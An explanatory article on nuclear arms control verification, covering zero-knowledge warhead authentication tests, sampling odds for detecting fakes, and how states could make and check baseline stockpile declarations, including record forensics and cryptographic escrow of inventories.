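# Authenticating warheads and verifying that a stockpile declaration is complete

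## How does checking a warhead differ from checking a stockpile declaration?

Verification in nuclear arms control means checking whether a state has told the truth about its weapons and kept its promises about them. It includes two tasks that newcomers easily confuse. The first, item authentication, is establishing that an object, usually a closed container, has a genuine nuclear warhead inside. The second is establishing that a state has correctly declared how many warheads it owns. This requires inspectors to authenticate each declared object. They also need grounds to believe that the state owns no other warheads, which they cannot get by examining the declared ones.

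### Warheads and the material inside them

A nuclear warhead is the part of a missile, bomb or shell that holds the nuclear explosive. Every warhead needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice this is plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium with at least 20 per cent of the isotope uranium-235. The useful isotopes make up more than 90 per cent of the fissile material in today's warheads, though Fetter (2003) notes in *Stockpile declarations* that a less pure grade also works, with some loss of yield, safety and reliability.

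A bomb can be made from a small amount of material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, uses the term "significant quantity" for roughly the amount from which a state might make a first bomb. In the glossary of its 2014 study *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington security organisation, puts this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or HEU containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

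Fissile material is the hardest and most expensive part of a warhead to produce, so a state's stock of it limits how many warheads the state can build. When technicians take a warhead apart, the plutonium and HEU components remain and can go into another one, which makes it unclear what should count as one warhead. Fetter asks at what point in disassembly an object should stop counting, and suggests it could be when the owner has destroyed a vital element such as the high explosive, or has isolated the fissile components and stored them separately.

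### Why the treaties counted missiles

Washington and Moscow mostly avoided that question in their treaties. START I, the 1991 arms reduction treaty, defines a warhead as "a unit of account used for counting", and the US State Department explained that the term never described a physical object. Negotiators assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile or bomber, and the total was that number multiplied by the number of missiles or bombers. If the rule gave a missile type ten warheads, fifty such missiles counted as 500 warheads, regardless of how many they carried.

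Fetter gives practical reasons for focusing on missiles, bombers and launchers (the silos and submarine tubes that missiles are fired from) rather than warheads. They are much easier to count, far harder to hide and more expensive, and a state's ability to deliver warheads over long distances matters more than the size of its stockpile. Secrecy was another reason. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points to the long-standing difficulty of checking a nuclear explosive directly without revealing its design.

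*Future Verification Challenges for Nuclear Arms Reductions* (DeLand, 2013) describes how inspectors moved closer to the warheads over time. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, inspectors monitored the gates of missile factories and used radiation detectors to tell one Soviet missile type from another. Under START I, they counted launchers. New START, signed in 2010, also let them count the warheads deployed on randomly chosen missiles and bombers. Even then, according to DeLand, inspectors used radiation detectors to confirm that an item declared non-nuclear was non-nuclear, whereas authenticating a warhead means confirming that an item declared to be a warhead is one.

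New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that the treaty also set a limit of 800 on deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers combined, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The treaty neither limited nor counted stored, tactical (shorter-range) or retired warheads.

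According to Kowitt and colleagues, the last data exchanges gave 2,893 deployed warheads for the two countries together. Expert estimates in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) put each country's total at roughly 4,000, with about 1,700 on deployed strategic systems. The two deployed figures differ, but either one leaves more than half of the combined arsenals outside the treaty's count.

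Governments knew about the gap and tried to close it. During the debate on START I in 1992, the US Senate called for arrangements to monitor stockpiled warheads and fissile-material plants. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1994 to exchange detailed figures on their total stocks, and the United States presented a draft text the following June, but Russia declined to discuss it. A 1997 plan to include warhead inventories in a START III treaty stalled, mainly over missile defence, and the treaty that Presidents Bush and Putin signed in 2002 had no verification provisions. Fetter, who recounts this history, says the Senate was worried about "breakout", in which a state quickly mounts reserve warheads on missiles and bombers it already has.

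### Since February 2026

Even the partial count has now ended. The Independent's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The suspension had already cut off the exchange of data. President Trump rejected Putin's offer to keep to the central limits for another year. On 11 February, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would still stay within them for as long as the United States did. Inspectors cannot check that pledge, and Höller (2026), in *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says*, observes that each side now depends on its own intelligence assessments.

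Breakout is a concern again, at least in rhetoric. In *Гатилов*, a July report for the Russian state outlet Vesti, Mamrov (2026) relays a claim by Russia's envoy in Geneva that Washington has confirmed it is ready to draw on its "return potential", meaning warheads it could put back on delivery systems, and to refit some aircraft for nuclear use. This is weak evidence of American plans, since it comes from a diplomat in a dispute over who let New START lapse. But it does show that each side watches for the warheads the treaty left uncounted.

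Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from the following month, finds no negotiations under way in any format. European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) mentions Cold War measures that Washington and Moscow still carry out, such as advance notice of missile launches. These notices reduce the chance that a launch will be fatally misread, but they don't show how many warheads either country has.

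### Correctness and completeness

A future agreement that limited warheads themselves would have to start from a baseline declaration, which is a state's first statement of how many warheads, or how much material, it holds. Inspectors would measure later changes against it. The declaration could be as short as three totals or as long as an itemised inventory. The Nuclear Threat Initiative distinguishes two properties such a declaration should have.

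A declaration is *correct* if it accurately describes what it covers. Inspectors test this by observing, measuring and sampling what the state presents to them. A declaration is *complete* if it includes everything the state had to declare, so completeness depends on what the agreement requires. A declaration under New START could be complete and still omit every warhead in storage, because the treaty did not require the state to declare them. Under an agreement on total stockpiles, the same declaration would omit thousands of warheads that the state had to declare.

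Inspectors can establish that a declaration is correct by examining the objects at known sites. Showing that it is complete takes a different kind of evidence, because it means ruling out undeclared warheads everywhere else in the country, and even one bunker containing them would make the declaration incomplete.

The word "complete" has a different meaning in cryptography, where a proof procedure is complete if an honest prover with a true claim passes it. That meaning also appears in this field because some of the warhead tests that reveal the least borrow from zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a claim is true and reveal nothing else. "Proof completeness" is a safer name for the cryptographic property.

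A warhead test has proof completeness if it passes every genuine warhead. If a state declares 1,000 genuine warheads and presents them all, but keeps 150 more in a tunnel, its declaration is incomplete even though the test works perfectly. Conversely, a test that rejects one genuine warhead in twenty lacks proof completeness, even if the state has declared every warhead it owns.

### The arithmetic of a hidden stock

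The Nuclear Threat Initiative puts the difficulty into one equation. In slightly simplified notation:

*N*(*t*) = (*D* − *X*(*t*)) + *U* + *M*(*t*)

*N*(*t*) is the number of warheads the state has at time *t*. *D* is the number it declared at the start, and *X*(*t*) is the number dismantled since then. *U* is the number it held at the start but did not declare, and *M*(*t*) is the number it has secretly made since the start.

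In a hypothetical case, a state declares 1,000 warheads and inspectors watch it dismantle 400 of them. The state has also hidden 150 warheads and has made none in secret, so its true total is (1,000 − 400) + 150 + 0 = 750. The inspectors can vouch for only 600, even if their work is flawless, every declared warhead is genuine and every dismantlement is real. Their count and their records would be the same if the state had hidden no warheads, or 500. If the state then made 10 warheads a year in a secret workshop for five years, *M*, the number made in secret, would rise to 50 and the true total to 800, but the inspection records would not show the change.

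Better authentication improves the bracketed part of the sum. If 50 of the 400 dismantled items were dummies and the state kept the real warheads, *X* would be 350 and the total would be 800 instead of 750. A good test at the dismantlement plant would detect those 50 dummies, but it would not affect the 150.

The hidden stock also weighs more as the declared one shrinks:

| Declared warheads remaining | Hidden warheads | True total | Hidden share |
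|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 1,150 | 13% |
| 600 | 150 | 750 | 20% |
| 100 | 150 | 250 | 60% |
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 100% |

Governments could tolerate the gap for so long partly because 150 hidden warheads change little when each side has thousands, and missiles and bombers limit how many it can use. If a country declares only 100 warheads, the same 150 would make up most of its arsenal. After supposed abolition, they would be its entire arsenal, while other countries might have none.

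Verifying the declared warheads is still useful if the state has hidden others. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that if the state later reveals the hidden warheads, or is forced to, inspectors can add them to a count they have already verified.

### Three tasks, all of them inside the list

For declared warheads, the same study lists three tasks for inspectors. They must authenticate each item and identify it uniquely, so that the state cannot count one warhead twice or swap it for a fake. They must also maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the item has been from the time they checked it until its final dismantlement.

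If a state leaves a warhead off its declaration, nobody presents that warhead for authentication, and it has no inventory entry to which an identifier could belong. There is also no monitoring record of its movements, because such a record begins when an item enters the system. Inspectors could authenticate, identify and track every declared warhead without error for thirty years and learn nothing about the undeclared one. Once every declared warhead has a unique identifier, a warhead without one is evidence of a violation wherever it turns up, but somebody still has to find it.

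*Verification Challenges* (Acton 2011), a paper for a UN disarmament conference, divides the verification of abolition along similar lines into three tasks. The first is to verify that states do not divert declared civilian nuclear material to weapons. The second is to verify that declared warheads are dismantled, together with their delivery systems, launchers and related facilities. The third is to verify that there are no undeclared warheads, components, materials, activities or sites.

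The bracketed part of the equation corresponds to dismantlement, and the two terms after it correspond to absence. Civilian material is relevant to the final term, *M*, because a state that wanted to build warheads in secret could divert material from a declared plant, draw on an undeclared stock, or produce new material at a hidden site.

When Acton wrote, the IAEA had been safeguarding declared civilian facilities for over five decades. Russia and the United States knew how to verify the destruction of missiles, bombers and launchers, but no warhead's dismantlement had ever been verified. Acton thought a "good enough" method for doing so could be achieved with sufficient effort. He was less optimistic about finding hidden stocks, because warheads are small and easy to move, and their owner can easily shield their radiation. He called detecting such stocks the biggest single challenge in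 verifying disarmament, and the one that had attracted the least attention.

His argument is also awkward for people who design warhead tests, because it implies that a more reliable test makes hiding warheads more attractive. If inspectors can reliably check declared warheads, a state that means to cheat has little reason to try to fool them with an elaborate dummy when it can leave some real warheads off the list.

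## What does a zero-knowledge warhead test prove, and what does it leave out?

Inspectors can find a dummy warhead hard to recognise, even up close. In 1967 the US government rehearsed the monitored destruction of nuclear weapons at four Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) plants, mixing 32 fakes with 40 real weapons due for retirement. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Final Report on FT-34* describes inspection teams that varied in size and level of access. According to an AEC memo on the exercise, even inspectors with x-ray photographs did not always tell the real weapons from the fakes.

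Closer access would help, but it would also reveal more of the design to the inspector. The usual answer has been an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurements, keeps them inside and shows only a green or red light. The warhead's owner must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector that nobody has rigged it to show green. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, point out that nobody has proved that both sides could trust the same device.

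In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a test in which nobody measures the secret data, so no device has to hide it.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of a pair. Bob picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair. If the totals are equal, Bob can be fairly confident that the bags held equal numbers. He still can't tell how many marbles were in each bag, because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets.

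### How the test works

In the warhead test, neutrons take the place of the marbles. A source fires them through an object at an array of detectors, and the pattern of counts behind the object forms a radiograph, much like an x-ray. An inspector who saw this radiograph would learn much about the warhead's design. The proposed detectors contain tiny superheated drops that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. These detectors need no electronics, and anyone can count the bubbles afterwards.

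Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the procedure in detail in 2013. They call the inspected state the host. With one reference warhead and one item to test, it runs as follows:

1. The two sides bring the reference warhead and the test item to a dismantlement site in sealed containers, keeping watch over both on the way.
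2. They agree on a target count, which every detector should show at the end. It is the highest count that any detector would register with nothing in the beam.
3. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions she wants to use.
4. The host knows the design, so he can work out how many bubbles the reference warhead will add to each detector. He secretly preloads each detector with the difference between that number and the target. Together, the preloads form a negative of the reference warhead's radiograph.
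5. The host offers two arrays preloaded in this way. The inspector chooses at random which one goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the test item.
6. The neutron source irradiates both objects, and the inspector counts the bubbles.

Suppose the target is 1,000 bubbles per detector and the reference warhead would add 300 to one detector. The host preloads that detector with 700. Behind a genuine warhead of the same type, it ends up at about 1,000, as does every other detector in the array, so the image is flat. The inspector already knew the target, so she learns nothing about the design from it. A fake that lets more neutrons through might add 400 bubbles instead, bringing the detector to 1,100.

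Neutron counts vary by chance. With a target of 1,000, the typical variation is the square root of 1,000, or about 32, so a reading of 1,100 is off by about three times the typical variation. Differences too small to detect reliably with one detector can still show up across many. In a simulation, Glaser and colleagues replaced the tungsten rings of a test object with lead ones, and 60 to 65 detectors were enough to bring the chance of missing the swap below 1 per cent.

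The test protects design secrets only if the host is honest. If an item does not match its negative, a residual image appears that can reveal something about the design to the inspector, so a host who tries to cheat risks exposing secrets as well as damaging his reputation.

### The odds of catching a fake

The random choice in step 5 makes cheating risky. Suppose the test item is a fake that adds 400 bubbles where the reference warhead adds 300. If the host knew which array would go behind the fake, he could preload that array with 600 bubbles and the other with 700, and both would end at 1,000. But he has to prepare both arrays before the inspector chooses where each one goes. If she happens to place them as he hoped, both images are flat. If she swaps them, the reference warhead's array reads 900 and the fake's reads 1,100, which reveals the cheating.

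Preloading both detectors with 700 would be worse for the host, because the detector used on the fake would then read 1,100 whatever the inspector chose. The host's best chance of avoiding detection is one half.

The two sides can repeat the test with fresh preloads and a fresh random choice. The host escapes *n* rounds only if he guesses right every time, which has probability (1/2)^*n*. The inspector therefore catches him with probability

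1 − (1/2)^*n*

This comes to 50 per cent after one round, 75 per cent after two, 96.9 per cent after five and 99.9 per cent after ten. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015), a set of slides for a talk at Los Alamos, gives 95 per cent for five rounds, which is slightly too low.

A fake has a 50 per cent chance of passing one round. Philippe and colleagues describe this as a 50 per cent probability that the objects are identical after one successful round, but that probability also depends on what the inspector believed beforehand. If she thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the item was a fake, one flat result lowers this to about 5 per cent, and five lower it to about 0.35 per cent.

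The same paper also gives 1 − (1/2)^*n* as the test's proof completeness, the chance that a genuine item passes. That is hard to justify, because a genuine item matches either array, so the random choice between them doesn't affect whether it passes. Noise, however, can make a genuine item fail. In their simulations, Glaser and colleagues set the alarm so that 5 per cent of genuine items failed and needed another test. At that setting, a genuine warhead would get through five rounds without a false alarm 77 per cent of the time. Adding rounds therefore catches more fakes but also leads to more retests.

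Testing many items together can replace repeated tests of each one. Philippe and colleagues imagine a host who wants to prove that 25 items are identical to a reference item. He prepares 26 negatives, and the inspector randomly assigns one to each item, including the reference. If one of the 26 items is fake, the host needs a negative that fits it, and he escapes detection only if the inspector pairs the two. The chance of this is 1 in 26, so she catches him with probability 1 − 1/26, or about 96 per cent, after measuring each item once.

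The calculation extends to any number of fakes. Suppose *k* of the 26 items are fakes, all built alike, and the host has prepared *k* negatives to fit them. There are C(26, *k*) ways to choose *k* of the 26 items, and only one puts the *k* negatives behind the *k* fakes. The inspector therefore catches the host with probability 1 − 1/C(26, *k*).

| Fakes among the 26 items | Chance of catching the host |
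|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% |
| 2 | 99.7% |
| 13 | over 99.9999% |
| 25 (all except the reference item) | 96.2% |
| 26 (including the reference item) | 0% |

The jump between the last two rows comes from the reference item. If it is genuine and every other item is fake, the host has a 96 per cent chance of failing the test. If the reference item is a fake of the same kind as the others, all 26 items match, every image is flat, and the inspector could repeat the test for years without detecting the fakes.

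### What a flat image establishes

After a run of flat images, the inspector knows that the items she tested match each other and the reference item, within the agreed tolerances and with a small chance of error. She can call them warheads only if she has another reason to believe the reference item is a warhead.

A panel convened by Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, examined the proposal in September 2014 and reached the same conclusion. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues write that without an authenticated reference, all the items could be "statistically equivalent to an empty container". Their longer 2015 account, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, concludes that needing such a reference "essentially pushes the problem of warhead authentication elsewhere".

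The panel thought the inspector's last-minute choice was valuable because it gives her grounds to believe that the objects are the same even if she cannot watch the measurement or check that the equipment is identical. But Marleau and colleagues also warn that each measurement could take tens of minutes to hours, so she could not repeat it hundreds of times per warhead, though by the formula ten rounds would be plenty.

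Glaser and colleagues suggest taking the reference warhead from a randomly chosen deployment site. But in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian still call establishing an authentic reference warhead an open question.

The neutron-beam method that Kowitt and colleagues proposed in May 2026 supports the same kind of conclusion. Inspectors measure a reference object, which the paper calls a "golden copy", then measure a candidate under the same conditions. They use a statistical test agreed in advance to decide whether the two match. If they do, the inspectors accept the candidate as genuine because they have already accepted the golden copy. In the demonstration, a thin plate of highly enriched uranium stood in for the golden copy and a plate of depleted uranium for the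 fake.

A match also does not show the inspector what the warheads have in common, such as how much plutonium each one contains. Not knowing that amount is a problem for anyone trying to account for all of a state's plutonium.

### Drawing a sample from the list

A state with 1,000 declared warheads might not let inspectors test them all. Inspectors could test a random sample instead, and their chance of finding a fake would depend on the size of the sample.

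Let *N* be the number of declared items, *d* the number of fakes among them and *n* the number that inspectors draw, never drawing the same item twice. There are C(*N*, *n*) possible samples, and C(*N* − *d*, *n*) of them contain no fakes. If the test never misses a fake, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

For a declaration of 1,000 warheads, this gives:

| Declared items tested | 1 declared item is fake | 5 are fake | 50 are fake | All are genuine, but 150 warheads are undeclared |
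|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 40% | 0% |
| 50 | 5% | 23% | 93% | 0% |
| 100 | 10% | 41% | 99.6% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Testing a modest sample is a good way to detect large-scale fakery. If one declared warhead in twenty is a dummy, fifty tests will probably find at least one. Small numbers of fakes are much harder to find. If there are only five, inspectors need to test about 450 items to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

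An imperfect test makes cheating harder to detect. If inspectors run one round of the zero-knowledge test on each item they draw, each fake in the sample has an even chance of passing. With 50 fakes and 50 items drawn, the chance of catching the state falls from 93 per cent with a perfect test to about 72 per cent. Five rounds per item would recover most of the difference.

The last column stays at zero because inspectors draw their sample from the declaration. An undeclared warhead is not among the *N* items, so inspectors cannot select it even if they test every item on the list.

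### Warheads that never reach the test

More rounds of the test do not help detect undeclared warheads either. Suppose one state declares 1,000 warheads and keeps 150 more in a tunnel, while another owns 1,000 and declares them all. Both present 1,000 genuine warheads and preload the detectors honestly, so each possible result is exactly as likely in one state as in the other.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why this matters. For the inspector's suspicion that the state has a hidden stock, it reads

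new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if there is a hidden stock ÷ chance of the result if there is none)

If the two chances are equal, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds do not change. An inspector who thinks there is a one in five chance of a hidden stock will still think so after ten thousand flat images. For a suspected fake, the corresponding fraction is one half, so each flat image halves the odds that the item is a fake.

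The definition of zero knowledge leads to the same conclusion. Philippe and colleagues write that the inspector can do nothing after the test that she could not have done by simply believing the claim, which in this case is that certain items match. An inspector who believed that from the start would know nothing about what was in the tunnel, and a perfect test would tell her nothing more about it. In the marble example, Bob can be as sure as he likes that the two bags are equal without finding out whether Alice has left a third bag at home.

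A zero-knowledge warhead test does not show whether a state has covert warheads outside the verification regime. Glaser and Goldston, inventors of the test, list this question under completeness, next to the words "Also (very) important, but not discussed here". Sealing the whole declaration cryptographically would not help, because a seal stops the state from altering its list later but does not reveal warheads it left off.

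A state that has left warheads off its declaration has every reason to present genuine ones for testing, so a long run of passed tests is not by itself evidence of good faith. The detectors would give the same readings whether or not the state had hidden warheads, and anything inspectors infer about its honesty depends on their judgement of how governments behave. A failed test, however, would certainly make them more suspicious of the rest of the declaration.

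### Fakes at the dismantlement plant

The test is still useful against hidden stocks, because a state that has declared all its warheads could later create a hidden stock by handing over dummies for dismantlement and keeping the real warheads. Vavrek and colleagues give this as the reason future agreements may need to verify individual warheads. The dummies could have the right shape but a cheaper material, such as reactor-grade plutonium, or the right material in a shape that would not work as a weapon.

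For every dummy that passes the test, the state keeps a real, declared warhead that the records now show as destroyed.

Running five rounds of the zero-knowledge test on every item would make it very difficult to pass off dummies as warheads. If the reference warhead is genuine and the detectors can tell dummies from real warheads, a single dummy has a 1 in 32 chance of passing, and ten dummies have about a one in a thousand trillion chance of all passing. Sampling gives weaker protection. If ten of 400 items due for dismantlement were dummies and inspectors tested only 40 items, they would miss all ten about a third of the time, even with a perfect test.

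A state could also keep some of the material from each warhead. Inspections that check only a few agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, are vulnerable to this because the host knows exactly how much it can remove and still pass. Comparison with a reference warhead is stricter. In 2012 simulations by Glaser and colleagues, it clearly revealed the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from a warhead's core. Taking that much from each of ten warheads would yield 8 kilograms, the IAEA's significant quantity.

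The test covers only the moment of measurement, so seals and monitoring have to continue until the warhead has been taken apart. Otherwise, the host could swap it after it passed. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* describes laboratory work in which Philippe and colleagues compared unclassified objects this way without revealing their structure. But according to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried, under an arms control agreement, to confirm to another state that it has dismantled its weapons.

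## How could a baseline declaration be made and checked?

The shortest useful baseline declaration lists how many warheads a state owns, how much HEU, and how much separated plutonium (plutonium extracted from spent reactor fuel). Fetter describes four levels of detail, starting with totals like these, and suggests that states move from one to the next as arsenals shrink and confidence grows.

| Level | Warheads | Fissile material |
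|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total number | Total mass of plutonium and of HEU |
| 2 | Numbers by type and status, such as deployed or in reserve | Mass by grade and by chemical and physical form |
| 3 | The same numbers for each site | The same masses for each site |
| 4 | Serial number, location and status of each warhead | Location, mass and composition of each item or container |

Inspectors can do little with the first two levels, because they don't know where to go. The third level lists the sites, which an enemy could use as targets. Fetter thought the United States, Russia, Britain and France could accept this risk because they keep submarines at sea that an attack could not destroy. When he wrote, China may have relied on keeping its warheads' locations secret. For a small arsenal, even declaring only a total carries some risk. If a rival has located 60 warheads and the declared total is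 60, the rival learns that it has found them all and may be tempted to attack.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative suggests that a state could also start by declaring a single category of its stock, such as warheads in storage or the plutonium recovered from dismantled warheads.

Fetter proposes that states also declare, from the start, how many warheads they have assembled and dismantled each year since their first nuclear test, and how much plutonium and HEU they have produced and used. Inspectors looking for omissions need these historical figures more than the current total.

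### What governments have published

Nuclear-armed states have published stockpile figures only when they chose to, and no inspector has checked the totals. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted in 2005 that neither the United States nor Russia had declared how many weapons it had in its stockpile, and that there had been no measures to confirm the numbers.

The United States has released the most information about its nuclear arsenal. By the early 2000s, according to Fetter, it had published the size of its stockpile for each year from 1945 to 1961, the number of warheads it retired or dismantled up to 1994, and a detailed history of its plutonium. It hoped that other nuclear powers would follow, but only Britain did, publishing an account of its plutonium and promising to keep fewer than 200 operational warheads. By 2014, according to the Nuclear Threat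 Initiative, the United States, Britain and France had declared the size of their arsenals.

Disclosure of stockpile sizes has been uneven since then. In 2021, the British government raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads and stopped publishing how many were operational. In July 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration reported that the United States had 3,748 warheads in September 2023. Russia and China have never published a total.

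In 1995 Washington gave Moscow a draft agreement that asked for current totals, the number of warheads dismantled each year since 1980, and the fissile material produced each year since 1970. Fetter quotes the American chair of the talks, who had the impression that this went well beyond what some of the Russians were prepared to consider. Inspectors would need yearly figures like these to check that a declaration is complete, but a reluctant state may be harder to persuade to provide them than to provide a total.

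### Tags and serial numbers

Once a declaration lists individual warheads, inspectors must be able to match each entry to a warhead. A serial number may be enough. Otherwise, they can attach a tag to the warhead or its canister, such as a bar code or a hologram under tamper-proof tape. They can also record the microscopic pattern of a patch of its surface, which is as distinctive as a fingerprint. Fetter points out that the IAEA routinely tags civilian nuclear material and that START I provided for tags on mobile missiles.

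Tags make it easier to show that a declaration is incomplete. *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2005 study, considers the case where someone finds a warhead that is missing from the declaration. Without tags, the owner can claim that the warhead has just moved and the list is out of date, which is hard to disprove. Tagging the declared warheads removes this excuse, so a single untagged warhead is direct evidence of a violation.

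A state might try to get around this by putting a copy of a valid tag on a hidden warhead. Inspectors would detect the copy only if they saw both warheads, or saw one while knowing that the other was somewhere else. Tags therefore have to be hard to copy, and a first count is safest when no warhead can move during it.

### Two directions of checking

An auditor can check that a company owns the goods on its stock list by picking entries and looking for the goods in the warehouse. To check for goods left off the list, she has to start from another source, such as delivery notes, and confirm that each delivery was recorded on it.

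Inspectors have the same two options. Suppose a state has assembled 1,600 warheads of one type, taken 430 apart and exploded 20 in tests. It therefore has 1,150 left, of which it declares 1,000 and hides 150 in a tunnel. Inspectors who go from the list to the stores find all 1,000 declared warheads and nothing amiss. Inspectors who begin with the assembly plant's records calculate

1,600 − 430 − 20 = 1,150

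and see that the declaration is 150 short. The National Academies assume that every assembly and disassembly left an entry in the plant's operating records, so a state that wants to hide warheads has to falsify some of those entries. It can pretend that it never assembled the missing 150, that it took them apart, or that it exploded them.

Each lie would force the state to falsify or explain other records. If the state deletes 150 assemblies, it leaves gaps in the serial numbers. It could avoid gaps by hiding the last 150 warheads it built, so that the numbers end at 1,450. But then the plant's records would show it idle in months when another country's satellites may have photographed heavy traffic at the gates. If the state instead invents 150 disassemblies, it has to account for the plutonium, which comes to 600 kilograms at an assumed 4 kilograms per warhead. That plutonium should be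 in a declared store but is still in the tunnel, so the state would have to falsify its plutonium accounts too. Invented test explosions would conflict with other countries' seismic records.

Inspectors can sample the entries rather than trace every one. If they draw 50 of the 1,600 assembly entries at random and ask what became of each warhead, the chance that at least one entry belongs to a warhead in the tunnel is over 99 per cent. But the state may have a forged disassembly record ready, so the value of the method depends heavily on how well inspectors can spot a false record. If they recognise such a forgery one time in ten, a sample of 50 has about a 38 per cent chance of catching the state, and a sample of 200 about 85 per cent.

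### Testing records for forgery

Inspectors can examine paper records with the standard forensic techniques for questioned documents, which the National Academies expect to reveal any recent alterations. Periods of unusually low assembly or high disassembly would deserve a closer look, as would rates that are too regular, because invented figures may be smoother than real ones. Old satellite images provide a check that the state doesn't control.

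Others come from the laws of physics. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a little HEU and a large amount of depleted uranium, called tails, and all the uranium-235 that goes in must come out in one or the other. The National Academies give an example in which 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, containing 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235, yields 4 kilograms of HEU at 90 per cent enrichment and 996 kilograms of tails at 0.35 per cent. The HEU contains 3.6 kilograms of the uranium-235 and the tails contain the other 3.5.

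If the plant's owner wants to keep a quarter of the HEU secret and records only 3 kilograms, the owner has to account for the missing uranium-235 by recording the tails at about 0.44 per cent instead of 0.35. If the tails are still in their cylinders, inspectors can measure them and check that figure. Gaseous diffusion, an old enrichment method, uses a great deal of electricity, so inspectors can also compare the records with power bills. For plutonium, they can compare a reactor's declared production with its fuel deliveries and monthly heat output.

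These checks are weaker when the records are poor. A state may have lost or destroyed its originals, and the National Academies warn that electronic records may be impossible to authenticate. In the early years of most weapon programmes, managers cared more about output than about bookkeeping. They probably kept good records of warheads, plutonium and HEU, but less accurate ones of natural uranium, tails and reprocessing waste, which inspectors need to complete their calculations. A lost record or honest error can look much like deliberate concealment. Fetter therefore urged governments to assemble their histories while the people who ran the plants were still alive to explain the discrepancies.

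Nearly all of this evidence also comes from the state under inspection. It is partly independent of the declaration because different people wrote the records, usually decades earlier and for other purposes. A government that has planned its deception for years could still prepare a consistent set. It would have to make the warhead records match the material records, and make both match what foreign intelligence services know, without knowing everything those services have learned.

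### Sealing a list

States could make a detailed declaration early and reveal it gradually. Fetter proposed in 2003 that Russia and the United States exchange encrypted lists of every warhead, then hand over the keys in stages, first for the totals, later for figures by type and site, and eventually for individual warheads. Glaser and Philippe returned to the idea in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017) because most states were still reluctant to make baseline declarations.

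The usual tool is a commitment, which seals data now so that its owner can reveal it later. The owner runs an entry and a long random number together through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the entry, or find a second entry that gives the same string. Without the random number, an adversary could hash a series of guesses, such as "40 warheads at site A", and see which one matched.

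A Merkle tree lets the owner open one entry and leave the rest sealed. The owner hashes the sealed entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single string, the root, remains. Once the root is public, changing any entry would produce a root that does not match the published one. To prove that an entry was in the original list, the owner reveals it and the few hashes that link it to the root.

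Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed such a tree for North Korea, which might see a full declaration of its nuclear sites as a target list for an American attack. They lay a grid of 151,200 points over the map of the country, spaced one minute of latitude and longitude apart. Each point has a place in the tree, which holds either a sealed description of a site or a sealed statement that there is no site there. They expect between 100 and 200 real sites. North Korea could hand over the root, which would fit on a slip of paper, before negotiations began.

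The empty points make the scheme useful for checking completeness. If the United States suspects a site, it gives North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea opens that point of the tree. If the site is on the list, the two sides can wait and inspect it later. If it isn't, North Korea has to accept a special inspection. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk gives North Korea a reason to seal a complete list from the start.

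That argument depends on how good American intelligence is, because the escrow gives North Korea no reason to list a site it is confident nobody will ever suspect. North Korea also learns from each question which place the Americans are watching, so the Americans may hesitate to ask about the places that interest them most.

If inspectors found the state's tunnel with 150 warheads five years after the declaration, a seal would prevent the state from producing a list that included the tunnel and claiming that it had declared the site all along. That would be the seal's only real effect in this case, because it would not help inspectors discover the omission.

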